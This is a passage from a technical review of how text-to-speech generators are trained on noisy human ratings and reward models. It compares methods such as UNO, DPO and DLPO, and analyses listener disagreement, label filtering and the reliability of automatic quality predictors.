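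No judge could get all the split panels right, because the label depends on who was on the panel. The last row estimates that a judge that always made the same choice as a very large panel would match 70% of the split verdicts. This estimate uses the earlier bell-curve assumptions and the reliability of 0.64 calculated for one listener in this test. The trained judges therefore missed most of what they could have learned about these pairs, but unreliable labels also lowered their scores. In Spanish, one judge had a smaller gap between its accuracy on pairs with strong agreement (76%) and on split pairs (62%).

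Reinforcement learning added 3.9 points when listeners agreed but did not improve results when they disagreed. It also lowered the judge's F1 score on individual qualities from 52% to 48%. The reward ignored qualities for which the correct answer was a tie, so nothing kept the judge's answers on those qualities from drifting.

SpeechCritic's probabilities guide only the labeller. The labels are single verdicts, so the finished judge does not directly predict how divided listeners would be. Huo and colleagues tried to recover some of this information by collecting 20 answers per comparison from each of five judges. If a judge's answers agreed more often on comparisons it got right, agreement would be a useful measure of confidence. But agreement was higher for a correct verdict than for a wrong one only 58 to 68% of the time, where 50% would be chance.

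### Is the predicted variance really disagreement?

A model could seem to predict how much listeners disagree when it has only learned which clips are good, because ratings have little room to spread near the ends of a five-point scale. If the average rating is m, the variance cannot exceed (5 − m) × (m − 1), which is 4 for an average of 3 but only 0.76 for an average of 4.8.

Differences in how people use the scale also increase the variance. A panel with one strict and one generous member will seem to disagree about every clip. Pooling several listening tests can have the same effect. When audio is unlike the training data, that data doesn't constrain the predicted variance, so a high value may only reflect the lack of similar examples.

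It is better to test a predicted spread against the actual spread of people's answers than against the model's errors. *Uncertainty Decomposition via Cyclical SG-MCMC and Soft-label Learning for Subjective NLP* (2026) ran this test on emotion labels for text. Its method samples many plausible versions of a model, which helps to separate uncertainty about the model from spread in the labels (aleatoric uncertainty). Across emotions, the rank correlation between aleatoric uncertainty and annotators' disagreement was 0.49, with a wide 95% interval of 0.10 to 0.78, compared with 0.21 to 0.29 for three simpler methods. When the models trained only on the majority label, the correlation was 0.56, so even single-number labels contained some information about where people disagree.

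A convincing test for speech would need new listeners and clips that the model had not trained on. The researcher would choose clips with high and low predicted variance but similar predicted means, because ratings near the ends of the scale have less room to vary. Each listener would rate every clip twice. After correcting for listeners who rate consistently high or low, the researcher could check whether the clips with high predicted variance divided listeners more than the others did, and whether each listener took the same side both times, which would suggest differences in taste rather than noise.

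Testing a predictor of listener disagreement requires many ratings per clip. BVCC has eight, and their variance differs between clips hardly more than it would by chance. Even a perfect predictor would correlate with these variances at only about 0.3, so a weak correlation on BVCC would be little evidence against a model. For the distorted English speech, which has about 28 ratings per clip, the limit would be nearly 0.9.

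To check predictions for unfamiliar audio separately, a researcher could collect ratings for some clips of a new type of speech, retrain the model with them and compare its predicted variance for other clips of that type before and after. If the predicted variance falls sharply while new listeners disagree as much as before, much of the original predicted variance came from a lack of training data on that type of speech.

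## What happened when speech systems were trained on human judgements

Speech generators have improved after training on noisy human judgements, sometimes by a wide margin. It is harder to tell how much the quality of the judgements mattered, because the main experiments rarely changed only the ratings.

### 400 clips weighted by uncertainty

Chen and colleagues made one of the first direct attempts to train a speech system on human judgements, using uncertainty-aware optimisation (UNO). They had VoiceCraft, a TTS model that imitates a voice from a short recording, read each text in several unfamiliar voices. They then sorted 400 clips into 200 desirable and 200 undesirable ones, using simulated listeners in the main experiments. These simulators were evidential and flow models of the kind described in the previous section, trained on the SOMOS ratings. Each predicted a clip's average rating,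 which determined its group, and the spread of its ratings, which was used as its uncertainty, u.

UNO needs no pairs. For each clip it calculates

R = log(p / p₀),

where p and p₀ are the clip's probabilities under the new and original generators, as in DPO. Training then maximises

σ(R/u − Z) for a desirable clip,

σ(Z − R/u) for an undesirable clip,

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x). Z measures how far the generator has moved from its starting point overall, so a desirable clip has to become more probable by more than this general drift.

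Chen and colleagues divide by u so that the generator learns more from clips whose ratings are certain. The division has this effect at first, but the effect reverses as R grows. The table shows how strongly training pushes R upwards for a desirable clip when Z is zero.

| R | Clip's probability relative to the start | Push if u = 0.1 | Push if u = 0.5 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 1.00 | 2.50 | 0.50 |
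| 0.3 | 1.35 | 0.45 | 0.46 |
| 0.5 | 1.65 | 0.07 | 0.39 |

At the start, the certain clip pushes the generator five times as hard as the uncertain one. But the certain clip's curve soon flattens, and by R = 0.5 the uncertain clip pushes harder. With repeated training, the generator could end up changing most on the clips with the least reliable labels. Chen and colleagues went through the clips only once, so the early advantage of the certain clips probably mattered more than the later reversal.

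### Removing failures

In a test with ten listeners and 120 examples, the original VoiceCraft had a mean opinion score (MOS) of 3.38, compared with 4.06 for the version trained with UNO and 4.55 for human recordings. Training closed 58% of the gap to human recordings. The trained version also made far fewer reading errors, as measured by word error rate, which compares a speech recogniser's transcript with the intended text. The predicted MOS comes from a model that was not used in UNO's training.

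| System | Word error rate | Speaker similarity | Predicted MOS |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Original VoiceCraft | 8.4% | 0.84 | 3.65 |
| DPO, with human recordings as the preferred clips | 7.2% | 0.91 | 3.86 |
| UNO, flow simulator | 2.6% | 0.91 | 4.31 |
| UNO, evidential simulator | 2.4% | 0.92 | 4.28 |
| Human recordings | 2.0% | | 4.52 |

VoiceCraft sometimes repeated itself or broke off. After it was trained with UNO, listeners no longer heard either failure, only small errors such as a mispronounced or missing word. Almost anyone can hear that a sentence has broken off, so single ratings would probably have caught most of these failures.

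Fewer failures could also account for much of the rise in naturalness. If a fifth of the original clips had failed, with an average rating of 1.5, and the rest had averaged 3.85, the overall average would have been 3.38. Replacing the failures with clips of ordinary quality would raise it to 3.85, and that gain is more than two thirds of UNO's improvement.

A larger version of VoiceCraft failed less often before training, so there was less to correct. Training lowered its word error rate from 2.7% to 2.2% and raised its predicted MOS by 0.11, from 4.30 to 4.41, compared with a rise of 0.66 for the smaller model.

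Chen and colleagues also varied the smaller model's training clips.

| Training clips | Predicted MOS |
|---|---:|
| 200 desirable, 200 undesirable | 4.31 |
| The same numbers, with equal uncertainty for every clip | 4.24 |
| 50 desirable, 200 undesirable | 4.20 |
| 200 desirable, 50 undesirable | 4.01 |
| 5,000 desirable, 5,000 undesirable | 4.40 |

Using only 50 undesirable clips lowered the score by 0.30 points, more than four times the drop from ignoring differences in uncertainty. The researchers explain that the generator needs enough bad examples to cover the different ways it can fail. Using 25 times as many clips raised the score by only 0.09 points. But a simulator repeats the same mistakes however many clips it rates, so extra clips rated by people might have helped more.

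### Did the uncertainty weights help?

The version with equal uncertainties kept 0.59 of the 0.66-point gain in predicted MOS. The 0.07-point difference is small enough that another training run might reverse it, and the reported listening test did not include this version.

The weights had a larger effect on predicted disagreement. The predicted variance of listeners' ratings was 1.85 for the original VoiceCraft, 1.59 after training with equal uncertainties and 1.34 after training with individual ones. Chen and colleagues conclude that UNO trains the generator to produce speech on which listeners agree. However, the variances come from the same flow model that labelled the training clips, so the generator may have learned to produce speech for which that model predicts little disagreement, whether or not people agree.

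Less disagreement among listeners isn't always an improvement. Human recordings had a higher predicted variance (1.56) than UNO's speech, but also a higher predicted MOS. A generator that avoids everything some listeners dislike might sound blander than a person.

A developer can also penalise disagreement in the reward itself by subtracting a multiple of the predicted standard deviation from the predicted mean. Suppose a lively clip has a mean of 4.0 and a standard deviation of 1.2, and a plain clip has a mean of 3.7 and a standard deviation of 0.4. With a penalty of half the standard deviation, the plain clip gets the higher reward, 3.5 against 3.4. UNO's weights change how strongly the generator learns from a clip but not whether the clip counts as good.

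Chen and colleagues tried a standard-deviation penalty with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. Predicted MOS rose from 3.65 to 3.85, and the word error rate fell from 8.4% to 7.7%. They say the penalty made training more stable but report no run without it, so the experiment can't show what it contributed.

### Three human listeners

In a smaller experiment, three people replaced the simulators and sorted each batch of four clips into two pairs. A majority vote decided each clip's group, with an uncertainty of 0.1 if the vote was unanimous and 0.5 if it was two to one. The trained generator's MOS was 3.98, close to the 4.06 with simulated labels.

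The same three people also rated the result. Their score shows that the generator learned what they liked, but other listeners might have rated it differently. The difference between 3.98 and 4.06 is therefore weak evidence of whether human or simulated labels work better.

Three votes are also a crude measure of uncertainty, since random votes would still be unanimous for a quarter of the clips. Sorting each batch into a good half and a bad half adds more error, because two clips from a batch of four good ones become bad examples. UNO also varies the voice between clips, so a listener may pick the nicer voices. A generator can learn nothing useful from that preference, because the user chooses the voice it has to imitate.

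The experiment used about 1,200 judgements. Chen and colleagues did not train a version on one judgement each for 1,200 clips, which would have taken about as much listening. They also did not test equal uncertainties with the human labels.

### Where the fault lies

A label for a whole clip doesn't show which part of it went wrong. If a generator builds a clip from 500 units of sound and mispronounces a word that lasts 20 units, marking the whole clip as undesirable also makes the other 480 less likely.

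In *Fine-grained Preference Optimization Improves Zero-shot Text-to-Speech*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025) instead marked the faulty stretch of speech and trained the generator only on that part. For faults that disrupt the rest of the sentence, such as repetition, they marked everything from the start of the fault. They compared this method with UNO and ordinary DPO on another TTS model, CosyVoice. The table shows the results for English.

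| Training | Word error rate | Predicted MOS | Failed clips |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 6.97% | 3.98 | 24% |
| DPO on whole clips | 6.54% | 4.04 | 13% |
| UNO | 4.79% | 4.03 | 12% |
| DPO on faulty stretches | 3.15% | 4.01 | 5% |

*A clip failed if its predicted MOS was below 3 or its word error rate was above 20%.*

UNO again reduced reading errors much more than ordinary DPO did. Marking the faulty stretches reduced errors further but did not raise the predicted MOS above UNO's. In Chinese, the predicted MOS was 3.83 with marking and 3.94 with UNO. Yao and colleagues selected their preference pairs by automatic scores for intelligibility, sound quality, speaker similarity and duration, so the comparison doesn't show how well UNO handles disagreement between real listeners.

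### A reward about as accurate as one listener

Shen and colleagues trained a reward model on averaged ratings and tested it on 490 dialogues from a different speech model. The reward model's scores correlated at 0.465 with listeners' average ratings. Correcting for errors in those ratings gives a correlation of about 0.56 with true quality.

A single listener would do about as well. Each dialogue had at least five raters. If each had exactly five, the published agreement implies a reliability of 0.31 for one rating. The correlation between one rating and true quality is the square root of that, also 0.56.

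This level of accuracy was enough for a large improvement. During reinforcement learning, the speech model gave four answers to each of 9,200 spoken prompts, and GRPO compared their rewards. Shen and colleagues ran the reward model repeatedly on every answer and averaged the scores, which reduces random variation but doesn't correct mistakes the model makes every time. Weak but consistent preferences can still add up over as many as 2,000 training steps.

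The 82% win rate for naturalness comes from 50 test prompts, of which the trained model won 41, lost 6 and tied 3. With so few prompts, the 95% interval runs from about 69% to 90%. Each result was the majority verdict of five raters, after the researchers removed outliers, and a majority vote makes a preference look stronger than it is for individual raters. If each rater had chosen the trained model 73% of the time, it would have won about 87% of the prompts with a winner, as it did.

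Some of the improvement may have come from the words rather than the voice. The reward was the plain average of several scores, one of which favoured casual, simple language. Raters heard answers that could differ in wording as well as sound.

The reward model's correlation with listeners' ratings rose from 0.249 when it was trained on 500 rated dialogues to 0.465 when it was trained on all 4,579. Shen and colleagues also trained the version trained on 500 further with reinforcement learning, rewarding it for scores close to the averaged ratings. It began to give nearly every dialogue the same score, and the correlation fell to 0.012. When most averages lie close together, a constant score is usually close to the right one, but it is useless as a reward because it doesn't distinguish better dialogues from worse ones.

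### Training on comparisons

Zhang and colleagues trained two kinds of reward model on the same comparisons. One gives each clip a single score, and the other generates written reasoning before scoring both clips. On the easier test pairs, where listeners had fully agreed, the first model picked the preferred clip 72.7% of the time. The second did so 77.2% of the time, or 79.4% with a majority vote over ten attempts.

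Both models were less accurate on higher-quality speech. In a separate test, each pair contained a human recording and a high-quality commercial imitation of the same voice. The single-score model picked the human recording 50.4% of the time, no better than guessing, and the reasoning model picked it 62.4% of the time. A generator trained on the single-score reward might therefore stop improving before it reached human quality.

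The researchers then trained a new TTS model in four ways. Three used naturalness judgements from *SpeechJudge*. The fourth used INTP, an existing collection of clip pairs that reflects only how intelligible the clips are. Experienced speech researchers compared the resulting models with the original.

| Training | Clips that matched the text | Gain in naturalness |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 84% | 0 |
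| DPO on intelligibility pairs | 87% | 0.18 ± 0.07 |
| DPO on human naturalness judgements | 91% | 0.16 ± 0.08 |
| DPO on pairs labelled by the reward model | 91% | 0.21 ± 0.12 |
| Reward model scoring new clips during training | 90% | 0.25 ± 0.09 |

*On the naturalness scale, 1 means slightly better than the original model and 2 means much better.*

All four methods helped, but even the largest gain was only a quarter of the way from no difference to "slightly better". The margins of error overlap, so the test can't rank the methods. Training directly on tens of thousands of human naturalness judgements improved naturalness no more than training on intelligibility pairs did. This fits the evidence from UNO that removing obvious errors accounts for much of the benefit.

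The best result came from having the reward model judge the new generator's own speech. The human judgements covered clips from other TTS models, which may make different mistakes, and this could explain part of any difference in results. The experiment did not include training on individual votes or on each clip's share of votes.

### What filtering by agreement discards

Developers often clean their data by keeping only the pairs on which judges agree. Suppose 70% of listeners prefer clip A to clip B, and the dataset contains many similar pairs. With three listeners per pair, the labels would be:

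| Labels kept | Pairs kept | Share of labels favouring A | Score gap a reward model would learn |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| One vote per pair | 100% | 70% | 0.85 |
| Majority of three | 100% | 78% | 1.29 |
| Unanimous votes only | 37% | 93% | 2.54 |

A majority vote already exaggerates the preference, and requiring unanimity triples the score gap. Requiring unanimity also removes most close calls. It keeps 86% of pairs on which 95% of listeners agree, but only 25% of pairs that divide listeners evenly. The reward model is therefore trained on fewer examples of the small differences that matter most when all the clips come from one good generator.

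Zhang and colleagues took the majority vote on each pair and dropped ties, which reduced 99,000 pairs to 79,000. They then removed pairs in which the two clips' word error rates differed by 12 percentage points or more, because listeners tended to prefer whichever clip was easier to understand. This left 44,000 pairs for training and testing. The second step focuses the reward model on naturalness, but it also removes many of the obvious failures from which UNO's generator seems to have learned the most. A developer who uses such a reward may need a separate reward for reading the text correctly.

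In *UniSRM*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) used a stricter filter for a reward model that judges several kinds of speech. Google's Gemini chose the better clip in each pair, and then three people voted. For the final stage of training and for testing, the researchers kept a pair only if at least two people agreed and their choice matched Gemini's. Three people choosing between two clips always produce a majority unless someone marks the pair as unusable, so most of the filtering depends on whether that majority agrees with Gemini.

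Keeping only the pairs where the majority of listeners and Gemini agree works well if they make independent mistakes. If the majority is right 80% of the time and Gemini 65%, they agree on 59% of pairs, and 88% of those labels are right. But the filter can also remove the evidence of a real human preference. Suppose 100 pairs each contain a lively clip and a cleaner, flatter one. The majority prefers the lively clip in 70 of them, while Gemini always prefers the clean one. The filter keeps only the other 30 pairs, so the reward model learns that people always prefer clean speech.

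UniSRM chose the same sample as the listeners in 65% of the filtered test pairs. The experiments measured how well it judges speech, not what a generator learns from it.

Zhang and colleagues kept the pairs on which Gemini disagreed with people. Their reasoning model first imitated Gemini's explanations for 25,000 pairs on which Gemini agreed with the human label. Reinforcement learning on the other 17,000 pairs then raised the model's accuracy from 75.3% to 77.2%. The human labels on those 17,000 pairs are probably wrong more often than the rest. If 15% of all the labels were wrong and Gemini's mistakes were independent of those errors, about 24% of these labels would be wrong. The higher accuracy suggests that these difficult pairs were useful despite the extra noise.

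### Automatic predictors as rewards

A developer can avoid collecting new judgements by using an existing MOS predictor as the reward, but the listeners whose ratings trained that predictor never heard the new generator's speech.

In *Fine-Tuning Text-to-Speech Diffusion Models Using Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, Chen, Byun and colleagues (2025) used UTMOS to train a version of WaveGrad 2, a diffusion model that turns random noise into speech in many small steps. They compared several algorithms with their own, DLPO, which penalises the generator for getting worse at its original training task. They checked the results with NISQA, a second predictor that was not used in the reward.

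| Training | UTMOS | NISQA | Word error rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 2.90 | 3.74 | 1.5% |
| Imitating clips in proportion to their reward | 2.18 | 3.00 | 8.9% |
| Policy gradient without a penalty | 2.69 | 2.96 | 2.1% |
| Policy gradient with a penalty for leaving the original model (DPOK) | 3.18 | 3.76 | 1.1% |
| DLPO | 3.65 | 4.02 | 1.2% |
| DLPO's penalty without the reward | 3.16 | 3.45 | 1.4% |
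| Human recordings | 4.20 | 4.37 | 1.0% |

The same reward made the speech better or worse depending on the algorithm, so a failed training run does not by itself show that the ratings behind the reward were too noisy.

The improvement was also smaller on the second predictor, NISQA. DLPO raised UTMOS by 0.75 points but NISQA by only 0.28. DPOK raised UTMOS by 0.28 but barely raised NISQA. Training with DLPO's penalty alone raised UTMOS by 0.26 and lowered NISQA by 0.29, so a higher UTMOS score does not guarantee better speech. Human listeners preferred DLPO's speech to the original model's 67% of the time, which is stronger evidence of a real improvement.

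The original WaveGrad 2 model scored well below human recordings, so it had room to improve. UTMOS is much less reliable on modern speech. On the *SpeechJudge* test pairs, it chose the clip that listeners preferred only 53.7% of the time. Shen and colleagues tested its successor, UTMOSv2, on their in-house TTS dialogues and found that its average scores had a correlation of −0.19 with human ratings. Using it as a reward for those dialogues could have made the speech worse.

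### The missing comparison

None of these experiments compared training the same generator on single ratings of many clips with training it on several ratings of fewer clips, at equal cost. Researchers could run much of this test on the ratings that Shen and colleagues collected, without new labelling. Their reward model trained on 500 dialogues used about 3,400 ratings, because the dataset averages 6.8 ratings per dialogue. A second reward model could be trained on 3,400 dialogues with one randomly chosen rating each.

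The earlier budget formula predicts that the single ratings would give less than half the variance for a simple reward model and a reliability of 0.25. Testing both reward models against panel averages for new dialogues would show whether a large neural network also benefits from single ratings or memorises their errors.

The researcher would then train one generator with each reward model and ask listeners which generator sounds better. If listeners preferred one 55% of the time, a test would need about 780 independent comparisons to have an 80% chance of detecting that preference. Fifty prompts, as in the GSRM evaluation, would be far too few. Each plan would also need several training runs, because two runs with the same ratings can give different results.
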